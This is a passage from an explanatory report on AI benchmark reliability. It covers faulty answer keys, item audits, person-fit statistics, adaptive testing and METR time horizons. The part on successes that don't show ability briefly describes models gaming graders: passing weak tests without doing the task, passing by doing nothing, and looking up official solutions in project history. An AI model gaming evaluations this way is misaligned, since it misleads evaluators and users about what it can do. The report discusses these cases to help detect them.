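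*Beyond accuracy* (2026) provides evidence that consistency also matters in real work. It tested 12 models three times each on automating medical assessments. Most were highly accurate when they completed the task, but several that did perfectly on one run failed completely on another. It concluded that reliability from run to run determined which models were usable more than average accuracy did. This supports repeated testing in general, but it is less relevant to easy failures like those in HFE. Users can see when a run fails outright and start again, whereas a wrong count or colour may pass unnoticed into later work.

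HFE can't settle the dispute, because it tests models on single questions, without outside tools or a larger task in which they could discover their errors. A more direct test would put the same questions inside longer tasks, such as checking stock from photographs, and count how many errors reach the final result.

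## When is one surprising success or failure only noise or a faulty question?

The hardest solved item and the easiest failed item are the least reliable entries in a table of results. Any result can be wrong, because models make lucky guesses and careless slips, and test designers make mistakes in questions, answers and marking. These errors are rare among ordinary results, but the most surprising result out of thousands is quite likely to be one of them.

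### Failures on faulty items

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the answer key is wrong for 5% of them, and a model correctly answers 98% of the rest. It fails 19 of the 950 sound items. It also appears to fail all 50 faulty ones, assuming it never gives the same wrong answer as the key. So 50 of its 69 apparent failures, or about 72%, come from mistakes in the answer key.

If f is the share of faulty items and a is the model's accuracy on sound ones, then

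share of failures that come from faulty items = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − a))

The share rises as models improve, even though the test stays the same.

| Accuracy on sound items | Failures on sound items | Failures on faulty items | Share from faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 380 | 50 | 12% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 50 | 91% |

The problem is worse for easy items. Suppose half of the 1,000 items are easy and the model is right on 99.9% of those with correct answer keys. It would fail about 25 easy items because of a wrong key and 0.5 because of its own mistakes. The easiest item it failed would almost certainly be faulty.

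Running the test again doesn't solve this problem, because a wrong key marks a correct answer wrong every time. If the model's own failures were random slips, it would fail almost no sound items in all four runs, but it would be marked wrong on all 50 faulty items each time, so those would look like its most consistent weaknesses.

### Lucky successes on hard items

Suppose 500 items are beyond a model's ability, but it has a 1% chance of guessing the answer to each. It will solve about five with one try at each. With ten tries at each, it will solve about 48 at least once, because 500 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 48. The hardest item it solved would then be one of these lucky guesses.

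An evaluator could filter out lucky successes by running each of the 48 solved items ten more times and counting only those the model solves at least twice in those runs. A lucky item has a 0.4% chance of passing this check, so probably none would pass. An item with a true pass rate of 0.5 would pass 99% of the time, but one with a true pass rate of 0.1 would pass only 26% of the time. The check would therefore also discard most of the items that the model can solve but rarely does.

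### Audits of older benchmarks

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty questions in 15 older benchmarks, many of which were considered saturated, in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the benchmarks' answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One problem they removed from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, began with ten stalls of cows and later referred to twenty.

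The cleaned versions are called "platinum" benchmarks. A review of 300 GSM8K questions found faults in 27. Cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K and from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems. On a test of what pronouns refer to, cleaning reduced the average only from 16.6 to 15.0.

Some failures on easy questions were therefore real. In one pronoun question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models said "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error counts are weak evidence about current models. The method also misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the answer key.

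Faulty questions can change rankings as well as scores. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before a revision and the second-highest after it. According to *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, one or two poor questions can decide the order of the best models.

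### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Filtering against models raises the share of faulty items, because a question with a wrong answer key easily passes the filter. If 4% of the 70,000 submissions that Phan and colleagues tried on models had a wrong key, and the models failed all of those, faulty questions would have made up 22% of the 13,000 that went to expert reviewers.

In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using an AI agent that searches published papers and a review by independent experts. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds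 that published research supported about half of the answers, while about a fifth depended on interpretation. HLE's makers later did their own check and found an error rate of 18%. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143, but couldn't settle whether the other 689 were sound. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version. The gain was 30 to 40 points on questions whose original statement or answer was faulty.

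Many of HLE's unsettled questions may be sound, and some repairs may have changed only the explanation, so the questions outside the 668 were not necessarily all wrong. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, the two gains imply that about a quarter of the questions compared had a faulty statement or answer. This share is close to the results for chemistry and biology.

### Audits of coding benchmarks

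SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. It grades each solution with tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked the problems the engineers reported.

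The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions over details that the task didn't specify. One test required a specific function name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

The 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%. Three annotators reviewed every task before release, so even careful checking can miss many faults. These faults become easier to find once strong models fail the same tasks repeatedly.

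OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of them, while a separate review by engineers found faults in 249. The Decoder reports that in one broken task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

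### Successes that don't show ability

If all the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were impossible, no model could score above about 70%. Leading models reached 80.3%, so they must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes may come from good guesses about unstated requirements, but two other causes would make a model look more capable than it is.

First, a grader can accept bad work. OpenAI found SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The AI-assisted review flagged 4.1% of all tasks for this problem, and the engineers flagged 9.4%. These figures are the share of tasks where a model could benefit from weak tests, and they don't measure how often one did.

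A model may pass a weak test by accident, or exploit the grader by trying to pass the test instead of doing the task. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench counted empty responses as successes on some tasks, so an agent could pass those tasks by doing nothing. Coding agents can also look for the official solution in a project's saved history. Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks network access to prevent this.

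The second cause is contamination, meaning that a model's training data included test items or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

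If memory explains all 31 successes, it raised GPT-5.2's score by about six points, as much as the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months. To look for wider contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from three companies about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. Every model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

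Repeating a task doesn't rule out a remembered answer or a weak test. Either may let a model pass on every run, and the result will then look like a reliable ability.

### Statistics that flag suspicious results

Experts can't review every item in a large benchmark, so researchers use patterns in models' responses to decide which items to check first. If a single ability explains the results, models that solve one item should be more likely to solve any other. An item that strong models fail and weak models solve breaks this pattern, and a wrong answer key is one possible reason.

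Truong and colleagues used correlations between items to find the 50 most suspicious ones in each of nine benchmarks, then gave them to reviewers. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 were faulty and the other eight were sound. The method also needs results from many models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

Many of the faults were in the marking. The program that marked GSM8K answers accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions in the study were invalid, and about 28 of those had marking problems rather than an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

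Person-fit statistics apply a similar idea to one test-taker at a time, measuring how well a set of answers fits the scale of difficulty. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) lists uses of these statistics in human testing, including detecting cheating in exams and careless answers in surveys.

A common person-fit statistic for the Rasch model is called outfit. *TopicResponse* (2016), a study of online courses, explains how to calculate it. If x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and p is the probability of success that the Rasch model predicts, then

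z = (x − p) / √(p(1 − p))

Outfit is the average of z² over all items and should be about 1 when the answers fit the scale. Suppose a model of ability 0 attempts the five Rasch items used earlier, with difficulties of −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. If it solves the three easiest and fails the other two, outfit is 0.4. If it solves the items at −3, −1 and 3 and fails those at 0 and 1, outfit is 4.4. Both patterns have three successes, but the unexpected success at difficulty 3 has a z² of 20.

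*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a related statistic to results from 71 models on 11 medical topics. The statistic usually flagged a weak model's results if they included at least three successes on very hard questions, those that fewer than 20% of models solved. Luo and colleagues attribute these successes to the models' sensitivity to question format, but guessing is a simpler explanation for many of them. The questions were multiple-choice, and with four options a random guesser would get three of 12 right on average. The paper's statistical model makes no allowance for guessing.

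*Simplicity Above Elegance* points out that one of the most popular person-fit statistics doesn't follow a normal distribution when the test-taker's ability is itself an estimate, even if nothing is wrong. Many users assume that it does, and a threshold based on that assumption can raise more or fewer false alarms than intended. An unusual pattern also doesn't reveal its cause, which could be a guess, a memorised answer, a marking error or a real difference between skills.

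### Repeats, variants and expert review

Which check is worth paying for depends on the suspected cause.

| Cause of a surprising result | Repeats | Fresh variants | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky answer or careless slip | Usually reveal it | Usually reveal it | May reveal it |
| Wrong answer key | Don't reveal it | Often reveal it | Usually reveals it |
| Memorised answer | Don't reveal it | Often reveal it | May reveal it |
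| Weak or overly strict marking | Don't reveal it | Reveal it only if the marking changes | Usually reveals it |

Repeating the question is the easiest check, but it can't prove that a model never fails. A model that fails 7% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 40 runs in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with about 95% confidence would take roughly 300 runs without a failure.

Vendrow and colleagues checked two failures they had noticed by testing models on new variants of the questions. When asked which of two events happened second, three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, tended to name the first. Given new questions of this form, each of the three failed more than 85% of them. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded a whole-number answer up by one, as if the answer were a fraction. On new problems with a prime number as the answer, it did this 20% of the time.

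A program can produce many variants like these, but an expert may need weeks to write a variant of a research-level mathematics problem. The variant may also be easier or harder than the original problem, and then a different result doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

Expert review can handle the widest range of faults but costs the most. The audit of SWE-bench Verified needed at least 828 reviews, six for each of 138 tasks. Evaluators can save money by reviewing only the extremes. In the example at the start of this section, that would mean checking 69 apparent failures instead of 1,000 items.

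However, reviewing only failures biases the model's score upward, because every correction raises it while false successes stay in the results. Evaluators should also review the most surprising successes, along with a random sample of ordinary results to estimate how many errors remain. Even then, a poor prompt or missing tools may have caused a failure on a sound item.

### Sound items that cleaning could remove

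An item at the edge of a model's abilities can look just like a faulty one. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly always failed the question about which event happened second, though the question was sound and some other models had no trouble with it. A statistical filter could flag the question for that reason, and deleting it would hide a real weakness. The same could happen to many items in Humanity's First Exam, which looks for easy tasks that strong models fail.

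Filtering out faulty questions can also remove questions that test an unusual skill. Luo and colleagues kept only the questions whose results were related closely enough to a common ability within each medical topic. This removed 455 of their 1,100 questions (41%) and raised the accuracy of their predictions from 81.2% to 83.3%. It is unlikely that all 455 were faulty. In communication skills, only 31 of 100 questions remained, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the variety of skills in that topic. A filter like this produces a cleaner scale partly by removing evidence that models' abilities are uneven.

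The first correct solution to a problem that every other model fails can look like luck or contamination, and it may be hard to find anyone who can check it. Zhai and colleagues left 689 HLE questions unsettled because experts disagreed or the reviewers lacked the knowledge to check them. Some of these questions are probably faulty, but others may be among the hardest sound questions in HLE. They kept the questions in a separate set, with a note on the expertise needed to settle each one. An evaluator who keeps doubtful questions separate in this way can report a model's hardest solved item and easiest failed item both with and without them.

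## Can a test search for the boundary instead of covering every difficulty?

Repeated runs and expert reviews cost money, and in a fixed test much of that money goes to items far too easy or too hard for the model. An adaptive test, a method from educational testing, uses the model's answers so far to choose the next item. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies the method to safety tests, describes it as a loop of choosing an item that suits the current estimate of the model's ability, recording the result, and updating the estimate.

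### How much one run reveals

Under the Rasch model, a small rise in ability, d, raises the pass rate on an item by about p(1 − p) × d, where p is the current pass rate. The result of a single run has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the rise by this noise and squaring gives p(1 − p) × d². Statisticians therefore define the information in one run as

I = p(1 − p)

A run at a pass rate of 0.5 provides 0.25 units of information, and a run at 0.95 provides 0.0475. One run at 0.5 therefore provides about as much information as five at 0.95, or 25 at 0.99. An item's difficulty doesn't have to match the model's ability exactly, because an item one logit above or below that ability still provides 79% of the maximum information.

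Information adds up over runs, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With n runs at a pass rate of 0.5, the standard error is 2/√n. Even a perfectly targeted Rasch test therefore needs 100 runs to locate a boundary with a standard error of 0.2 logits.

### A six-item example

Suppose an evaluator has several items at every half logit of difficulty. Before the test, the evaluator guesses that the model's ability is 0, with a standard deviation of 2 logits. After each answer, the most probable ability is the value that satisfies

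ability / 4 = sum of (x − p) over the items so far

Here x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, p is the pass rate that the Rasch model predicts at that ability, and 4 is the square of the starting standard deviation. An unexpected pass raises the estimate much more than an expected one. The left side pulls the estimate towards the starting guess, which keeps it finite even if the model passes every item.

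The next item is always the one closest in difficulty to the latest estimate.

| Item | Difficulty | Result | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.0 | pass | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | pass | 1.80 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 2.0 | fail | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.5 | pass | 1.78 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 2.0 | fail | 1.45 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 1.5 | pass | 1.77 | 0.80 |

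A standard error of 0.8 logits is too large to rank similar models, but it is smaller than the standard error of about 1.2 that six items spaced evenly from −5 to 5 would give. An evenly spaced test would need about 15 items to match the adaptive test.

### Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built adaptive versions of six existing benchmarks, including MMLU and the commonsense test HellaSwag. They estimated the items' properties from published results for 102 models. Their statistical model extends the Rasch model by giving each item its own steepness, a, which changes the information in a run to a²p(1 − p). An item that is twice as steep gives four times as much information at the same pass rate. After each answer, the program picks the unused item that gives the most information at the current estimate of the model's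 ability, and it stops after a set number of items.

They tested the method, called Fluid Benchmarking, on versions of six language models saved at different stages of training. They measured how far a model's predicted rank on a related benchmark was from its true rank, and how much the results varied from one saved version to the next. The table shows the averages for 100-item tests, where lower is better on both measures.

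| Method | Error in rank | Variation between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Using IRT to score the answers produced most of the improvement in predicted rank, while choosing the items adaptively produced most of the drop in variation. On MMLU, the adaptive test beat random sampling on both measures with a fiftieth of the items. Its advantage in predicting rank was much smaller for long tests. With 500 items, the error was 8.3 for the adaptive test and 9.1 for random sampling.

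Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. Samples of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabeled questions when drawn at random and 0.01 when chosen by Fluid Benchmarking. Strong models do no better than weak ones on a question with a wrong answer key, so the question gets a low steepness and the program rarely picks it. Like the statistical filters described earlier, the program may also skip sound questions that strong models fail.

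Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used more data in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. Their system, ATLAS, has banks of 627 to 5,600 items from five benchmarks, each calibrated on more than 3,000 models. It allows for guessing, and it picks each item at random from the five most informative so that it doesn't rely too heavily on one type of question. It gives at least 30 items, then stops when the estimated standard error falls to a chosen level or when it has given 500 items.

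On HellaSwag, ATLAS needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 items in the bank. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the full bank by an average of 0.157, on a scale that runs from about −3 for near-random models to 3 for the strongest. Estimates from 100 random items differed by an average of 0.240. ATLAS had a smaller advantage in predicting the percentage score on the full benchmark, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the random items.

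ATLAS overestimated its precision on HellaSwag. It stopped at a standard error of 0.1, which should give an average error of about 0.08, but Li and colleagues observed about twice that. One likely reason is that the stopping rule treats the items' estimated properties as exact. Picking the items that look most informative also favours those whose steepness was overestimated by chance.

Difficulty estimates also become less accurate for newer models. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science test on models released before May 2024 and applied it to later ones, the average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

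ATLAS also discards items that more than 95% of the calibration models answer correctly, because they do little to distinguish between models. Failures on these items would be the most surprising, so ATLAS is poorly suited to finding the easiest item a model fails.

### When a model is stronger than every item

An adaptive test can only choose from the items in its bank. A model stronger than all the calibration models will quickly reach the items that none of them solved, and the calibration results can't rank those items by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the difficulty estimates regularly with results from new models.

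If the model passes those items too, the estimate depends heavily on the starting guess. Suppose the hardest items in a bank have a difficulty of 2 logits and a model passes 20 of them in a row. Its estimated ability would be about 4.8 with the starting standard deviation of 2 used above, but about 3.5 with a starting standard deviation of 1. The answers alone are compatible with any ability above about 4, with no upper limit.

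### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, creates new items when a model's ability falls outside the difficulty range of the item bank. It covers four categories, each with its own difficulty scale: constrained instruction following, refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal and resistance to sycophancy.

In constrained instruction following, a model has to complete a task while obeying precise rules, such as replying in a certain language or in the JSON data format. Each item combines one of 823 base tasks with up to three constraints, drawn from 83 types, and a program checks whether the answer satisfies the constraints.

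To build the bank, Wang and colleagues generated 500 random combinations and tested them on nine reference models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, running each model up to 40 times per item. They dropped an item if each model had either passed all of its first 14 runs or failed all of them. They estimate that this saved about a third of the runs in this category.

They then kept an item only if at least one reference model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 of the 500. Averaging the pass rates across models would have been a worse rule. If eight models always pass an item and the ninth always fails it, the average is 89%, but no model is near its boundary, so the item's difficulty is very uncertain.

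A Rasch fit to the remaining items placed the reference models' abilities between −1.25 and 0.96 logits. To test how much the scale depended on any one model, the researchers left out each model in turn. The order of the items hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.988, and no model's ability shifted by more than 0.045 logits. But about one in 20 difficulty estimates moved by more than half a logit, and in every category at least one moved by more than ten logits. The bank is therefore much better for estimating a model's ability than for identifying the hardest item it solved or the easiest item it failed.

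The test first gives a new model five items spread across the difficulty range. A program then repeatedly picks the most informative remaining item and runs the model on it 40 times. It stops when the ability estimate has changed by less than 0.02 logits for three items in a row, or after 50 items beyond the first five.

Wang and colleagues tried this on five models from families not represented among the reference models. For the four that were within the reference range for instruction following, the adaptive estimates differed from the estimates based on all 183 items by an average of 0.24 logits, although the formal standard error of the full estimates was only about 0.03. The gap probably arises because some items are easier or harder for a particular AI model than the Rasch model predicts.

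### Searching for items at a pass rate of 0.5

If a model's estimated ability stays more than half a logit outside the reference range for two items in a row, the program starts searching for new items. In each round, it picks a base task, a number of constraints and a compatible set of constraints, then runs the model on the result. The item earns a reward of

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

where p is the observed pass rate. The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5, falls to 0.5 at 0.25 or 0.75, and reaches 0 if the model always passes or always fails. A search for failures alone would instead favour items the model never passes, which could be far beyond its boundary.

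The program chooses tasks and constraints by Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible rewards for each one, draws a random value from each range, and tries those with the highest draws. Tasks and constraints that have worked well get more tries, while those with little evidence still get some. The program becomes more likely to use more constraints after an item that is too easy, and fewer after one that is too hard. The search ends once it finds 50 boundary items, reaches 1,000 rounds, or goes 200 rounds without finding a new boundary item.

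### Placing new items on the old scale

A pass rate of 0.5 means that an item's difficulty matches the new model's ability, but it doesn't show where on the scale they lie. The nine reference models, whose abilities are already known, therefore attempt each new item 40 times, and their results determine the item's difficulty. For example, if a reference model with an ability of 0.96 passes 31% of its runs, the item's difficulty is about 1.76. The program then re-estimates the new model's ability from the old and new items together. Placing 50 items on the scale takes 18,000 runs of the reference models.

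Wang and colleagues first tested the search on the nine reference models themselves. The items it found for each model had average predicted pass rates between 0.35 and 0.56, reasonably close to the target of 0.5. The rank correlation between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its items was 0.967, but this is somewhat inflated because each model's own results helped set the difficulty of its items. Without those results, it was 0.883. The search therefore found harder items for stronger models, but its predictions for individual items were less precise. Predicted and observed pass rates typically differed by 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model, while chance alone would account for about 8.

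Of the five new models, only Falcon-H1R-7B was above the reference range for instruction following. Its estimated ability on the original bank was 1.38 logits, which was within the half-logit margin, but Wang and colleagues ran the search on it anyway. Adding 49 new items raised the estimate to 1.76. For an item of difficulty 1.38, this would raise the expected pass rate from 50% to 59%.

It is unclear how much closer 1.76 is to the truth. When the new items were combined with only the items from the short adaptive test, the estimate rose from 1.28 to 1.99. That differs from 1.76 by 0.23 logits, far more than the two estimates' formal standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. The limit on answer length also cut off 22% of Falcon's runs on the original bank, and those runs passed less often, so the original estimate was probably too low for a reason unrelated to the range of difficulty.

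The same model provides better evidence in another category, refusal of harmful requests, where its ability was far above the reference range. The short adaptive test estimated its ability at 4.91, while the full bank gave 3.60. Adding new items brought the estimates much closer together, to 3.12 and 3.28 respectively, as expected if the original bank had too few items near the model's boundary.

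### Writing tasks to a target difficulty

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation searches for one item at a time. BeTaL, the method in *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025), instead adjusts the settings of a program that generates a whole set of tasks. It aims for a chosen average score, whereas BenchFill rewrites existing items to fill gaps.

A person first defines the settings that could affect difficulty. In a spatial reasoning test, for example, these include the size of a board and the number of times its pieces move or rotate. A designer model proposes values for these settings, and a program uses them to generate a small set of problems with known answers. The target model attempts the problems, and the designer model receives the score before proposing new values. After ten rounds, the program uses the best settings to generate a larger test.

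Dsouza and colleagues aimed for OpenAI's o4-mini to score 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They tried three kinds of task: finding sequences of arithmetic operations, tracking pieces on a board, and airline customer service based on *τ-bench*. The table shows the average gap between target and actual scores, in percentage points.

| Method | Arithmetic | Spatial reasoning | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
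| GPT-5 as designer, with feedback | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5 as designer, without feedback | 28.3 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| Random search that reuses good settings | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |

Feedback made a large difference, but the comparison with random search is less certain. Each experiment had only three repeats, and the 95% interval for GPT-5's result on spatial reasoning was 5.3 plus or minus 12.8. Its best settings had come within 0.4 points of the target during the search, so some of the apparent accuracy at that stage was luck in a small sample. On the spatial and airline tasks, making tasks easy enough was harder than making them difficult, with the largest gaps occurring when the designers aimed for a score of 90%.

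BeTaL's advantage is that its settings have a plain meaning, so an evaluator can use them to describe a model's limit. For example, the model's score might fall to 50% when the number of moves rises from five to ten. But as with any benchmark, an average score of 50% doesn't mean that the tasks lie at the boundary, and BeTaL doesn't place its tasks on a common difficulty scale. It also works only where a program can generate tasks and check the answers, and Dsouza and colleagues acknowledge that such programs don't exist for every skill.

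### Reference models, ingredients and judges

Searching for boundary items is easiest when the new model is only slightly stronger than the reference models. Suppose a leading model is six logits above the best reference model. On an item at the leading model's boundary, the best reference model would pass about 0.25% of its runs. It would have a 9% chance of passing at least once in 40 runs, so its results would provide little information about the item's difficulty. The nine reference models were small or mid-sized, and the five new models had no more than 14 billion parameters. Applying the method to today's leading models would require much stronger reference models, which cost more to run.

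The ingredients also limit how hard an item can be. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation uses at most three constraints per item. If a model satisfied each constraint 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 94% of items with three constraints. Lowering its pass rate to 50% would take about 34 constraints, many of which would conflict. Even then, the result would show the model's limit in following many rules at once, but not how well it follows one difficult instruction.

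Automated marking can mislead the search. If an item is so ambiguous that the marking is effectively random, its pass rate will be near 0.5 and it will receive almost the full reward. Comparing the reference models can reveal the problem, because weak and strong models will pass the item equally often. A consistent bias is harder to spot because it may affect every model in the same way. This risk is lower for instruction following, where a program checks the constraints, than for the other three categories, where a language model is the judge. Programs can contain errors too, and Wang and colleagues switched to the original benchmarks' code after finding three bugs in an early version of their own checker.

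### What a search near 0.5 leaves out

Adaptive tests use few runs on very easy or very hard items. They can estimate the middle of a success curve efficiently, but their estimates of the ends come from the curve's assumed shape.

Suppose two models have the same ability, but one of them also makes random slips on 3% of the items it would otherwise pass. On an item at the boundary, their pass rates would be 50% and 48.5%. An adaptive test would probably record this difference as an ability about 0.06 logits lower. On items five logits easier, the first model would fail 0.7% of its runs and the second 3.7%. In 400 runs each on such items, the first would fail about 3 times and the second about 15, which is enough to tell them apart.

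The same problem arises at the hard end. A model might occasionally solve a very difficult item by an unusual method, even though the Rasch model predicts almost no chance of success. A search that rewards pass rates near 0.5 would give that item almost no reward and continue with other items.

An evaluator who wants to find these results has to set aside some runs for them. With 4,000 runs, the evaluator could use 1,000 to locate the boundary and the other 3,000 on items well above and below it. The 1,000 runs would give a standard error of about 0.06 logits if the Rasch model held and the difficulties were known. Using all 4,000 near the boundary would only halve this to 0.03, which is already much smaller than the errors caused by items that don't fit the scale.

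## Can human working time serve as the scale of difficulty?

An ability score in logits means little to most people. Falcon-H1R-7B's score of 1.76 places it above nine reference models but doesn't show what work it can do. Human working time is easier to understand. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, its limit on tasks of that kind is four hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has turned this idea into one of the best-known and most disputed measures of AI progress.

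### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 ranged from one minute to about 30 hours, and seven were research problems of about eight hours each.

| Human time | Task |
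|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a trading program 30-fold with custom code for graphics chips |

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Unsuccessful attempts, which made up 272 of the 558 on the two longer sets of tasks, don't count towards the length. This can make hard tasks look short. If half the testers finish in four hours and the rest give up, METR records the task's length as four hours.

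Next, METR runs each model several times on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the usual number as six, and explains that reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The curve has the same S shape as the Rasch model's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Each doubling of the time lowers the log-odds of success by b. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero.

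The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/b doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is four hours and b is 0.6, the difference is 2.31 doublings, or a factor of about five. The 80% horizon is then about 48 minutes.

One simple explanation for why longer tasks are harder for a model is that every minute of work carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake. A model with a four-hour horizon would then complete a t-minute task with probability P = 2^(−t/240). The table compares this rule with the type of curve METR uses.

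| Success rate | Horizon if b = 0.6 | Horizon if the risk per minute is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 hours | 9.3 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 95% | 8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 1.2 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which matches the second column. A constant risk of failure would make them about a third as long. Success falls more gradually with task length than a constant risk predicts, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty.

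METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, show how large those differences are. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. As with a benchmark average, the success rate on many individual tasks is much higher or lower.

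### Why the suite needs tasks that models fail

Like any test of a capability boundary, METR's suite has to include both tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 usually failed so few of the tasks that the estimate of its time horizon became very uncertain. METR put the horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left less evidence to limit the estimate from above. If the horizon doubles every four months, the interval covers more than a year of progress.

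*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives two more reasons for the uncertainty. METR, where Cotra works, had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the human times for the long tasks were more often guesses. The suite contained 19 software tasks with estimated times above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably.

Converting logits into hours also magnifies errors. If b is 0.6, an error of half a logit in a model's ability changes its estimated horizon by a factor of almost 1.8, and an error of one logit changes it by a factor of more than three.

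METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. A month later, METR (2026) reported that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less, and that it needed to build much longer ones. In May, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon of about 16 hours was at the limit of what the suite could measure. The same day, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

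### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

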